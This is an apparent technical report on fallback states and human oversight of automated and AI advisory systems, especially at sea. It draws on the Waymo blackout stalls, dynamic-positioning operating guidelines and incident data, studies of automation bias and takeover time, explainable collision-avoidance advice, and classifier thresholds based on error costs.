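On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent and waits for the answer before proceeding.

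This fallback works well for one broken traffic light, and it coped for the first few hours of the outage. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Cars waited at intersections for replies, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the problem was a shortage of human attention rather than a general failure of the software to interpret dark signals.

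A queue of this kind can grow very quickly. If 20 agents each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits more than a few seconds. If demand doubles to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 waiting cars are causing an obstruction, and the last of them will wait more than seven minutes.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer among 829 vehicles. Many cars stopped more than once, so the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, overstates the number of cars when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion. The cars drove on after more than 96 per cent of the stops. The rest needed manual retrieval, which is consistent with the 63 retrievals that SFCTA reports. The effect on the city was still serious. At least three cars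 directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold.

According to Smith, a car that pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not has arguably not reached a minimal risk condition. On that view, the system should count as one that still depends on a human to take over. Smith also observes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free the cars in a particular order. Software that treats each car as independent could not work out that order.

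The underlying error is assuming that vehicles need help at unrelated times. Suppose 100 ships share a remote operations centre with five operators, and each ship needs an operator's full attention 1 per cent of the time. If these needs are independent, more than five ships will need help at once for only about five hours a year. If all the ships lose satellite positioning in the same minute, 95 will have no operator. The ships may also all head for the same anchorage. Each ship's fallback state could still have passed its own risk assessment, because each ship was assessed as if an operator and a space to anchor would be available.

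The MASS Code covers part of this problem. IMO asks applicants to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, treats abnormal situations involving several ships as alarms, and expects that a remote operations centre's failure will not put the ships it serves in an unsafe state. But each ship's fallback states go into its own record. An Administration would be wise to ask the centre for a combined plan that includes the largest number of ships the centre can bring to a safe state at once.

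Waymo's system now raises an internal alert when requests about dark signals surge, and the company can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The second change should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check when streets are most disorderly. Whether that is wise depends on how often agents corrected the cars, which Waymo has not published. If they prevented a mistake at one crossing in 1,000, removing that check would mean about seven bad crossings on a day like 20 December. The alert looks like the safer change because it lets Waymo begin withdrawing cars in an orderly way while agents can still answer requests.

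### Fallback when the system only gives advice

When an advisory system fails, the officer remains in charge of the ship, so the system's fallback is a change in what the officer sees or does. The designer can have the system withdraw its advice, have it keep showing the advice with a warning that it is unreliable, or have the crew return to a manual procedure.

Withdrawing advice makes sense when it is likely to be wrong and people would feel obliged to follow it. Airliners' collision-avoidance equipment, for example, stops giving instructions near the ground but continues to show and announce nearby traffic. Withdrawal is more dangerous for a system whose main output is a warning. When the small-boat detector is working and finds nothing, its screen shows no boats. If the screen looks the same after the detector shuts down, the officer will reasonably conclude that the sea is clear. The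 display must therefore make it unmistakable when the detector is not operating.

Flagging advice as unreliable preserves whatever value it still has. A detector running on one camera may still find most boats, and an officer would rather have those warnings than none. The flag has to be specific, such as "no detection on the port side", because a general caution leaves the officer to guess which advice to discount. Officers will also stop heeding a flag that stays lit for most of a voyage. Flagging helps little when the detector misses a boat.

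Only the manual procedure can make up for missed detections. On the cargo ship, this means waking the second lookout and slowing down. The time condition for an automatic manoeuvre applies here too, but it is less certain how quickly a person will notice the alarm and take over. Slowing down should come first, because it takes effect within minutes and gives the lookout time to reach the bridge.

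A manual procedure is available only while the organisation maintains it. A railway that fits an obstacle detector can return to its previous way of working when the detector fails, provided it has not since raised train speeds or removed the barriers at its level crossings. If the owner of the cargo ship later removes the second sailor from the crew, the detector will still be officially classed as advisory, but the fallback procedure in its approval will require a sailor who is no longer on board.

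## Dynamic positioning: operating limits and colour-coded states in daily use

Dynamic positioning (DP) uses a computer and thrusters to hold a vessel in place, often beside an oil platform or above a well. Drillships were using automatic positioning in the early 1960s, and standard control software relies on equations of the vessel's motion, with no trained model. DP is relevant here because its crews have for decades used decision support together with an operating envelope of written limits and a set of named states, each with a required response, and have reported much of what went wrong.

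A DP system measures the vessel's position with several position references, such as satellite receivers, lasers aimed at reflectors on the platform, and acoustic transponders on the seabed. Other sensors measure heading, wind and motion. The computer compares the vessel's position with the intended one, estimates the force of the wind, waves and current, and divides the necessary thrust among the thrusters. A DP operator watches the console and can take over with a joystick.

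A drifting rig can damage the well below it, and a drifting dive vessel can drag its divers with it. IMO therefore grades DP systems into three equipment classes. A class 1 vessel may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 vessel should survive the failure of any single active component, such as a generator, and a class 3 vessel should also survive a fire or flood in any one compartment. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance* (2012) recommends at least class 2 for drilling, diving and pipelaying, but accepts class 1 for work with a remotely operated underwater vehicle (ROV) in open water.

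### A decision support tool on paper

Before a job starts, the crew and their company set out its limits in a table called the Activity Specific Operating Guidelines (ASOG). Each row covers one condition, such as generator load or visibility, and each column a colour-coded status. The operator finds the column that matches the situation and takes the action at the top. The industry calls the table a decision support tool, although it involves no AI. *IN 1618* (2022), an information note from the sector's trade body, the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), uses the term, for example. A different activity or location needs a revised table. If one table covers several kinds of work, the strictest limits apply.

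### The worst-case failure

Many of the limits follow from the worst single fault that the vessel should survive. Designers state this fault at the outset as the worst-case failure design intent. In a common layout, each of two switchboards supplies half the thrusters, and the vessel should still hold its position if either switchboard fails.

It therefore can't use all its thrust in normal work. Suppose a vessel has $n$ equal groups of thrusters, each able to deliver thrust $C$, and the weather pushes with force $F$. After one group fails, the vessel holds position only if $F \le (n-1)C$. Before the failure, the thrusters' average load $u$ must therefore satisfy

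$$u = \frac{F}{nC} \le \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With two groups, the load limit is 50 per cent. In the example table in IMCA's *Guidance on operational activity planning* (2021), a load below 45 per cent is green, a load approaching 50 is advisory, and anything above 50 is yellow. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so a vessel that can withstand 50 knots with everything running should work in no more than about 35.

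Average thruster load can be low even when a single failure would overload a thruster. If two bow thrusters run at 60 per cent and two stern thrusters at 20, the average is 40 per cent, but if one bow thruster fails, the other would have to deliver 120 per cent of its capacity. In IMCA's *DP Conference Report 2025* (2025), Luca Pivano of DNV describes a new measure, effective thrust utilisation, that shows which part of the system is closest to its limit. Many vessels also have consequence analysis, conventional software that continually checks whether the vessel could hold position after its worst-case failure in the present weather and warns the operator if it could not.

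Engineers check the design intent first on paper and then at sea. A failure modes and effects analysis lists the components, how each can fail and what would follow. In proving trials, engineers cause some of those failures on the real vessel, for example by tripping a switchboard while it holds position. The Marine Technology Society recommends repeating these trials every five years, with smaller trials annually and new tests after modifications. It cites thruster software that raised its command to match a faulty feedback signal, a flaw that a test with correct signals would not have revealed.

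The value of the trials depends on their records. At IMCA's 2025 conference, Ben Hukins of the consultancy Global Maritime criticised handwritten results such as "as expected", which an outsider can't verify. IMCA's *Minutes of a meeting of Marine DP Committee* (2025) lists getting rid of "bad actors" in digital trials evidence among the committee's objectives for 2026, so the problem persists with digital records.

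### Critical activity mode and task appropriate mode

A vessel can hold position after its worst-case failure only if the crew have set it up correctly. Critical activity mode (CAM) is the vessel's most fault-tolerant set-up. It often keeps the switchboards disconnected from each other, so that an electrical fault on one side can't black out both. In task appropriate mode (TAM), the owner accepts that a single failure might exceed the design intent and cause a loss of position, because a risk assessment has found the consequences tolerable.

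The Marine Technology Society's *Defining Critical Activities Requiring Selection of Critical Activity Mode* (2014) says critical work typically tolerates little unintended movement, takes a long time to stop, or happens within 500 metres of another installation or vessel. Critical activity mode (CAM) is the default. Task appropriate mode (TAM) may be reasonable if the crew can stop the work before the vessel drifts far enough to do harm. The same time condition applies to fallback states. At 1 knot, a vessel takes about 16 minutes to drift 500 metres and about a minute and a half to drift 50 metres. IMCA gives the example of a construction vessel that works in TAM when it is downwind of an installation and more than 500 metres away, and in CAM when it is closer.

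The two modes differ in cost as well as risk. With the switchboards separated, more generators run at low load, which wastes fuel. IMCA's conference report puts the fuel saving from connecting them at up to 20 per cent on large vessels that can burn 20 tonnes a day. The committee's chair, Graeme Lorenson, asked delegates whether the industry was too risk-averse, but also whether it was misusing connected switchboards and TAM. Industry groups also differ on what counts as critical. At a 2013 workshop in Houston, drilling and construction representatives wanted to treat all DP work as critical until someone showed otherwise. Representatives of supply vessels, which regularly work close to platforms, did not fully agree.

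### Green, blue, yellow and red

IMCA defines four statuses, and describes the changes in the current edition, *Guidance on operational activity planning* (2025), as minor.

| Status | Trigger | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Equipment, weather and operations are within normal limits, and the vessel is in the agreed mode | Continue |
| Blue (advisory) | A limit is approaching, or something has failed but the vessel can still survive any single fault | Tell senior staff and assess the risk, then continue with precautions, return to green or go to yellow |
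| Yellow | The vessel has reached a limit, or still holds position but might lose it after one more failure | Prepare to suspend the work in a controlled way and be ready to move off |
| Red | The vessel can't hold position or heading, has exceeded a limit, or faces another emergency | Stop at once, protect people and move to a safe position |

A failed air compressor is an example of a blue state. The running engines don't need it, but a standby engine might not start without it. Losing one of only two bow thrusters is yellow, and a fire in a compartment critical to DP is red. After a yellow state, the crew should not resume work until they have restored the backup or fully assessed the risk of working without it. After a red state, they need an investigation, a repair and a successful test before resuming.

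Yellow is the most instructive status because DP crews act while the vessel is still in position. They start preparing to stop as soon as they can no longer count on the vessel holding position after another failure, which gives them time to leave while the equipment still works. Under the MASS Code, by contrast, a ship in a degraded state may continue.

IMCA's definitions make exceeding a limit a red state, but its example table is less strict in one place. It lists weather beyond the operating limits as only yellow and leaves the red cell empty. A crew that copied the example might have no written reason to stop at once in a rising storm until the vessel was already out of control.

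The row for position references has an entry in all four columns. For ROV work, the example requires at least three references of at least two types, and two may be satellite receivers. For instance, a vessel could use two satellite receivers and a laser aimed at the platform.

- **Green:** all three work and agree. They put the vessel 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres from its intended position.
- **Blue:** any reference raises an alarm or performs poorly. If the laser drifts to 12 metres, the median of the three readings is still within half a metre of the intended position, so the computer can identify the laser as the odd one out.
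- **Yellow:** the vessel loses one reference. If the remaining two disagree, the computer has no majority to go by.
- **Red:** the vessel loses more than one. Jamming can disable both satellite receivers at the same moment, in which case the vessel goes from green to red without passing through yellow.

False satellite signals, known as spoofing, are harder to deal with. If both receivers wrongly report 12 metres, the median is 12, and the computer may reject the laser, which is the only correct reference. The yellow and red triggers don't apply because no reference has been lost. The crew relies instead on two other checks. The green condition requires the satellite and laser positions to agree, and a separate row requires the operator to compare the DP position with the navigation system and the view outside.

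### Who signs

The master, the chief engineer, the DP operators and the watchkeeping engineers sign the completed ASOG. The charterer should also indicate agreement because, as IMCA explains, conflict can arise between the charterer and the crew. A charterer who has accepted a wind limit in port will find it harder to dispute offshore, when an idle vessel is costing money. IMCA says the table can free the operator to act independently, without fear of blame.

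In the IMCA example, the vessel may not resume work after a yellow or red status without the client's agreement, but the crew don't need that agreement after a precautionary yellow they called themselves. Without this exception, an operator who stopped early would need the client's agreement to restart, which would discourage caution.

### The operating record

IMCA has collected reports of DP events for more than 30 years. Its *DP Station Keeping Report Form* (2025) separates incidents, in which the vessel lost DP capability, from undesired events, in which it lost redundancy or had its capability compromised, and observations, which are lesser problems worth sharing. IMCA's *Minutes of a meeting of Marine DP Committee* (2026) record 260 reports from 177 vessels for 2025, up 20 per cent on the year before.

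IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) breaks down the 227 reports received by 18 December into 67 incidents, 119 undesired events and 40 observations, which leaves one report unclassified. The full-year figures for 2024 were 59, 115 and 43. Incidents therefore made up about 30 per cent of reports in 2025 and 27 per cent in 2024.

| Cause, 2025 to 18 December | Main | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
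| Thrusters and propulsion | 60 | 8 |
| Power | 44 | 14 |
| Computer | 33 | 23 |
| Position references | 30 | 5 |
| Electrical | 16 | 45 |
| Human | 12 | 35 |
| Sensors | 9 | 7 |
| Environmental | 8 | 13 |
| External factors | 6 | 12 |
| Mechanical | 4 | 28 |

The main cause is what directly affected the vessel, and the secondary cause is what led to it. If a thruster stops because a power module in its drive has failed, the main cause is propulsion and the secondary cause is electrical. This is why thrusters lead the main-cause column and are almost absent from the secondary one. People account for about 5 per cent of main causes but 18 per cent of secondary ones. Even the higher figure may understate their role, because each event has only one entry per column. Jennifer Evans, an IMCA adviser, told the 2025 conference that human factors contributed to more than half of undesired events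 in 2024.

External factors rose from 1 to 7 per cent of secondary causes over the full year, mostly because of spoofing, satellite-correction problems and scintillation (disturbance of radio signals in the upper atmosphere). They contributed to a larger share of incidents, 21 per cent, which suggests that these events are unusually likely to end in a loss of position, perhaps because one bad signal affects several references at once.

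These figures don't give a failure rate. Reporting is voluntary, although IMCA reminds owners of their commitment to report. Nobody counts the hours that vessels spend on DP. If the reporting fleet had spent 2 million hours on DP, 67 incidents would mean one per 30,000 hours; with 10 million hours, it would be one per 150,000. Unreported incidents would make the true rate higher in either case. IMCA collects working hours for its injury statistics, with 1.02 billion hours from 167 members (IMCA, 2026), so a similar count for DP looks feasible.

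The trend is equally hard to interpret. Offshore Engineer's *DP incidents still under-reported* (2016) gives 71 reports from 54 vessels for 2014, and IMCA's *Event analysis reveals common causes of DP failure* (2024) gives 177 events from 133 vessels for 2023. More owners now report, and they may report smaller events, so DP has probably not become several times more dangerous. Comparisons with later years will also need care because IMCA changed how it defines main causes in 2026 (*IN 1729*, 2026).

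### An incident: the reconnected generator

IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 04/23* (2023) describes a vessel that was operating an ROV beside an oil platform. The vessel was in CAM, with the switchboards separated and two generators on each. One of the port generators failed and tripped. The other port generator took over its load, and the vessel held its position.

The crew declared yellow, as their ASOG required. They recalled the ROV to its underwater docking frame and began to move the vessel away from the platform in a controlled manner. Meanwhile, the engineers looked for the fault, believed they had found it, and reconnected the generator while the vessel was still within 500 metres of the platform. This caused a voltage spike that blacked out the whole port switchboard, leaving only the starboard side in operation. This was the worst failure the vessel was designed to survive. IMCA reports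 no loss of position or contact with the platform.

Detection, the change of status, the recall and the departure all worked, and the bridge team followed the ASOG table, but the engineers bypassed it by reconnecting the faulty generator. The ASOG stated unequivocally that the crew should not reinstate machinery until the vessel was in a safe position, which in practice meant outside the 500-metre zone. Restoring the lost backup may have looked responsible from the engine room, but the vessel could hold position without that generator, so reconnecting it offered little benefit during the few minutes it took to leave.

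Engineers on another vessel in the same bulletin restarted a thruster twice after the same alarm. After a third shutdown, their next attempt ended in a partial blackout. A yellow status should therefore come with a list of actions the crew must not take. In IMCA's published example, the ban on maintaining station-keeping equipment appears in the introductory notes. An engineer who read only the generator row would be told to prepare to suspend operations, but not to leave the generator alone.

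### What carries over to AI advice

The owner of the small cargo ship could write a similar table for its boat detector, and the master, engineers and charterer could sign it before the voyage. Yellow might begin when the detector fails its self-test, with an instruction to slow down and wake the second lookout. The officer may not have missed a boat yet, but there would be no backup if they did. The exception for precautionary stops would also be worth copying, so that an officer who slows down because the display looks odd doesn't have to justify the delay to the charterer.

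Written authority to stop work does not guarantee that crews will stop in time. IMCA (2024) describes a supply vessel that lost position while working alongside a pipelaying vessel in gusts of about 40 knots. Alarms showed that it was outside its limits, but nobody stopped the job. No ASOG covered cargo transfers between ships, so the crew had no agreed limit to cite. An ASOG helps by removing blame for stopping, but stopping early is still expensive, and according to IMCA, crews in a building storm often begin to shut down too late because of pressure to keep working.

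The method for deriving the limits carries over much less well, because it depends on failure modes that engineers can list and test. Offshore Engineer's *New Guidance on DP Systems* describes IMCA's guide to DP components and how they might fail as a resource for failure analysis and annual trials. Engineers can test the effect of losing a generator by tripping it, but they have no comparable list of the scenes in which a detector might miss a boat. A second copy of the detector would add little protection, since it would tend to miss the same boats, just as two satellite receivers can follow the same false signal.

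DP also has trouble with plausible but wrong information. The 2023 bulletin describes a diving vessel in 25 metres of water with two satellite and two acoustic references. The acoustic references began to drift, probably because of reflections in the shallow water. The operator deselected one satellite receiver to recalibrate it, which gave the faulty acoustic references more weight, and the vessel moved off to follow them. Over the next 40 minutes, the crew recalibrated every reference in turn, and the vessel ended up 40 metres out of position. All four references were producing a signal when the trouble began, so a trigger based on the loss of a reference would not have fired.

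A DP operator can at least check the screen against the platform outside the window, but the officer of the cargo ship has no such visual reference when looking for an unlit boat at night.

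## How officers and operators respond to AI advice and alarms

Decision support rests on the premise that a competent person will notice bad advice and correct it in time. The person has to be paying attention, understand what is wrong, have enough time to act, and have the authority to overrule the system and be willing to use it. If $p_A$ is the probability of noticing, and $p_U$, $p_T$ and $p_W$ are the probabilities of the later steps given that the earlier ones succeed, the person corrects the error with probability

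$$P = p_A\,p_U\,p_T\,p_W$$

This product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If an assurance case is based on the officer spotting nine in ten of the boats the detector misses, but the officer spots only three in ten, seven times as many boats go unseen as estimated.

### What the MASS Code asks of people

Under paragraph 8.7 of IMO's MASS Code, the responsible crew and remote operators should be able to interpret a system's outputs, verify its decisions as appropriate, and override it. Under paragraph 10.7, the software should give people accurate, timely and unambiguous information, let them check its performance at any time, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk. The override for an autonomous navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

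The most demanding provision is that these people should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the task. IMO's reason is that operating without any human interaction has limitations. That is a good reason to have somebody in reserve, but it doesn't show that this person can do the job. Read literally, "always" would also forbid operators to leave the controls while the automation can operate safely alone, which Rødseth and colleagues would allow. The same paragraph says operators should have ample time to understand the situation, so the provision is more sensibly read as requiring them to be ready within the time the approval gives them.

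Readiness also depends on what the automation leaves people to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that supervisors of a reliable machine get little practice, yet must handle the hardest cases. IMO partly recognises this, since it wants watchkeeping duties to maintain attentiveness and remote operators to help validate systems in realistic conditions. An Administration could reasonably ask for measurements of how people perform during that validation.

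### Noticing a slow fault

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) measured how often seafarers notice a fault in an automated system. Researchers at Newcastle University put 60 seafarers through a half-hour watch in a bridge simulator and gave them a workbook to imitate the usual paperwork. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least a year at sea. After 12.5 minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift and the autopilot followed it, turning the ship to port by one degree a minute. The faulty compass still showed the intended heading, but a second compass and the electronic chart showed the real one. An alarm warned 12.5 minutes later that the ship was too far off its track.

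Nine people noticed the fault before the alarm sounded. Of the other 51, nine noticed it afterwards and 42 failed to recognise it. Eighteen people called the captain. Only eight, or 13 per cent of the participants, made the most important correction, which was to switch the autopilot to the working compass. Three completed the full diagnosis by also asking for tests of the steering gear.

These percentages don't transfer directly to AI advice, because the autopilot was conventional and a drifting compass is a different problem from a boat that goes undetected. The researchers suspect that participants would do worse on a real watch, since people in a simulator expect something to happen. However, 21 participants recorded a fault in the logbook, which might have helped the next officer find it.

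The results are consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine has not prompted them. For an officer who relies on the small-boat detector, the main risk is failing to act when the detector misses a boat.

Before the exercise, each participant watched a five-minute training video. Half saw one about situational awareness, automation bias and complacency, and 50 per cent of that group recognised the fault, compared with 10 per cent of those who saw one about autopilots, electronic charts and radar. This is a large difference for such a short video, but the first group had just heard that they should be suspicious of automation. The researchers did not test anyone a week later or include a group without training, so the lasting benefit could be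 much smaller.

### Alarm fatigue

Other alarms sounded every five minutes during the exercise to imitate a real bridge. The researchers think alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after hearing many that required no action, contributed to the poor response. They did not run the exercise with fewer alarms, so they cannot separate the effect of alarm fatigue from that of the distracting paperwork.

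If an alarm sounded every five minutes, an officer would hear 48 in a four-hour watch. If each one took 30 seconds to check properly, the checks would take 24 minutes. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. An officer who has found no hazard after checking the first 40 alarms has some reason to check the next one less carefully.

IMO asks designers to minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones, to show which alerts are urgent, and to give operators enough information to understand the consequences. These measures should reduce duplicates and save time on each alert. They do much less to prevent false alarms from a detector that repeatedly mistakes waves for boats, because ranking and explaining alerts does not make detection more accurate.

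### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket on its way from Bermuda to Boston, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the roughly 1,500 people on board was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the satellite receiver's antenna had come loose about an hour into the voyage. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed, without accounting for wind and current. It signalled the change with two small abbreviations on its display and a chirp that lasted about a second. The officers missed the chirp and did not notice the abbreviations for a day and a half.

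As a safeguard, the autopilot compared the satellite position with its own estimate. Both were now based on the same heading and speed, so they agreed and no alarm sounded. The crew had also left the depth alarm set to zero, so it could not warn them of shallow water. A separate radio-navigation receiver was working correctly, but the officers did not use it effectively as a check.

As the ship approached the coast, the chief officer saw a radar echo roughly where he expected a buoy and took it for that buoy, but it was a different one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. When lookouts reported unexpected lights and later blue and white water ahead, the second officer still did not change course.

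The crew had plenty of time and full authority to act, so their main failures were of attention and understanding. The false position also shaped how the officers interpreted the evidence against it. An AI display could have the same effect. If the small-boat detector sends its results to both the radar screen and the electronic chart, an officer who compares the two is checking the detector against itself.

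### Taking over in time

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed these studies and found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when a side task occupied their minds. The measured time usually ends when the driver starts to steer or brake, which can happen before the driver understands the situation. An officer who takes over a ship among several other vessels has to work out how those vessels are moving before acting.

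Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 gamers and navigators as remote supervisors. Each participant dealt with two critical events, one that the automation detected and handed over and one that the participant had to detect. Participants performed worse with 20 seconds available than with 60, and worse with three vessels than with one. Passive monitoring for half an hour rather than five minutes affected boredom but made little difference to performance, although a real watch is much longer. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall, so seagoing experience alone may not prepare someone for this work.

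Participants also performed worse without a decision support system, which is a good reason not to respond to automation bias by removing the advice. Imperfect advice can still be better than none, particularly under time pressure.

An approval needs to allow for slow responses as well as average ones. Suppose half of all officers take over within 30 seconds, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale. One officer in 20 will then need more than

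$$30 \times e^{1.645 \times 0.8} \approx 112 \text{ seconds}$$

At 16 knots, the ship travels more than a third of a mile in the extra 82 seconds. A trial with 32 people would include only one or two such slow responses, too few to say much about them. The trials should therefore focus on the conditions that slow people down, such as a busy radio or a second vessel in difficulty. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) also identifies handovers and emergencies as the situations where unsafe human actions are concentrated.

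### Whether explanations help

Many researchers hope that explanations will help officers catch errors. If a detector's screen marks every vessel it has taken into account, an officer who sees four boats outside but only three marks knows immediately that something is wrong. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation by Koen van de Merwe, found that showing navigators a system's reasoning affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, and recommends such displays.

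Sceptics worry that explaining advice makes it more persuasive whether or not it is correct. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that participants preferred information that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the added information did not improve every aspect of their awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

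A particular kind of explanation shows why both views are plausible. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, developed contrastive explanations, which tell the officer why the software prefers one manoeuvre to another. The software gives each possible manoeuvre a cost for collision risk, rule-breaking, and changes of course and speed, and proposes the one with the lowest total. To explain its choice $\tau^*$ over an alternative $\tau'$, it picks the cost $f$ on which the proposal has the largest advantage:

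$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_f\,\bigl[f(\tau') - f(\tau^*)\bigr]$$

The table gives an invented example.

| Cost | Turn to starboard (proposed) | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 6 |
| Change of course | 3 | 0 |
| Change of speed | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

The proposal's largest advantage is in collision risk, so the screen would compare how close the ship would come to the other vessel under each manoeuvre. This comparison is relevant and quick to read. But the method selects only reasons in favour of the proposal, so the explanation does not mention that slowing down would keep the ship on its route, although the officer can find the course and speed of each manoeuvre in a table on the same screen. The comparison also leaves out any boat the system has missed, so the explanation can describe the software's reasoning accurately even when the proposed turn leads straight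 towards that boat.

Jose and colleagues showed the method to four experienced officers in four recorded encounters. The officers rated it as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that it gave them enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. They found explanations most helpful when several vessels were nearby and often unnecessary when there was only one, and their ratings suggested that explanations added to their workload and slowed their reactions. The officers could pause and rewind the recordings, the software had perfect data on every vessel's position, and the study included no comparison without explanations. The study is good evidence that officers may want such a tool, but it did not test whether the tool helps them catch errors.

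Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed a larger group online about a simulated assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch. They assessed a simple encounter and a crowded one from still images, first unaided and then with the assistant's decision and the weight it gave to speed and rudder. Most found the output easy to understand. Respondents were neutral on positive statements about trust, and their trust hardly differed between the two encounters. They tended to disagree that the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

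The assistant's advice was always correct, so participants who kept to their plans may already have agreed with it. The survey did not test whether they would have rejected bad advice. In written comments, some participants warned that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic. Because these participants know the work, their warnings justify a long-term study of how junior officers' skills develop.

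Experiments that include wrong advice are more informative. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave students a simplified collision-avoidance task with an imperfect adviser. In the second of two experiments, 56 students each received 32 recommendations to turn, eight of them wrong. Half also saw how confident the adviser was.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
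|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence shown | 76.2% | 60.6% | 15.6 points |
| Without | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23.2 points |

The difference between the two rates measures how well people told good advice from bad. It was smaller for the students who saw the confidence figures, but neither compliance rate differed significantly between the groups, so the safest conclusion is that the figures gave no detectable benefit. The figures may also have been a poor guide to the adviser's accuracy, since they ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, while its accuracy ranged from about 59 per cent on hard problems to 100 per cent on easy ones. A display that reflected this wider range might have worked better.

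Explaining the system in advance looked more promising. In the first experiment, 72 students were told beforehand that the adviser took the collision rules into account. They followed 68 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 85 per cent in an earlier study, and followed more of its turn advice overall. The adviser's method had also changed, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. Advice counted as wrong if it scored worse on a combined measure of distance, efficiency and rules. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed farther from the other ship than those who rejected it, so the results may not apply to plainly dangerous advice.

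The wider evidence is more favourable to explanations. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which greater transparency substantially improved the accuracy of people working with automation. It also made them depend on the automation more, which helps when the advice is usually better than their own judgement but harms them when it is wrong. The studies support using explanations to help officers understand a system, but give little reason to rely on explanations to reveal its errors. Explanations that officers can check for themselves, such as marks on the vessels the system has detected, are probably more useful than reasons or confidence figures that they have to take on trust.

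Trust ratings are a weak substitute for testing this. In the first student experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in compliance. For the cargo ship's detector, it would be better to put officers through long simulated watches with and without explanations, hide some boats from the detector, and count how many of those the officers find.

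### Authority to disagree

The MASS Code makes the master responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, so formal authority is clear, but whether people use it is less certain. In one of the encounters that Jose and colleagues showed to officers, with two oncoming vessels, three of the four officers declined the software's proposal and wanted instead to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that departed from the collision rules. Experienced officers are evidently willing to overrule software when they have time to think and nothing is at stake.

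Officers have more reason to comply with AI advice on a real voyage. IMO expects ships to log enough data to reconstruct automated decisions, and to make it available to investigators. If an officer rejects good advice and has a collision, the logs will clearly show the mistake, but an officer who follows bad advice can blame the system. The logs are worth keeping, but a company that examines only the overrides that end badly will teach its officers to comply. It should also review cases in which officers accepted poor advice.

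## Classifier design: error rates, thresholds and abstention

The detector usually raises an alarm when its score exceeds a single threshold set by the designer. A higher threshold gives the officer fewer false alarms, but the detector misses more real boats.

### What makes the design formal

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For the small-boat detector, the input $x$ could be the last minute of camera and radar data, and the classes could be "unsafe", meaning that a boat is on a course that requires action, and "safe". In formal design, the designer states how likely each class is and how serious each kind of error is, or how often it can be allowed to happen, and derives the decision rule from these statements, so anyone who accepts them has to accept the rule.

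This makes disagreements easier to locate, because a reviewer who objects to a threshold has to say which cost, probability or error rate is wrong. But the statements themselves cannot be checked mathematically. Somebody still has to decide, for example, whether a boat that would pass 300 metres away counts as unsafe, and every error rate depends on that decision.

### A threshold based on costs

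Suppose the detector estimates a probability $p$ that the current minute is unsafe. If it warns, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, because the warning is wasted when there is no danger. If it stays silent, the expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, the detector should warn when the first figure is smaller, which means when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

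*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle that a classifier should choose the class with the lowest expected cost. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the classifier should raise an alarm when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A classifier that picks the more probable class uses a threshold of 50 per cent, which is right only if both errors cost the same. It would raise no alarm for a boat with a 40 per cent chance of being on a collision course.

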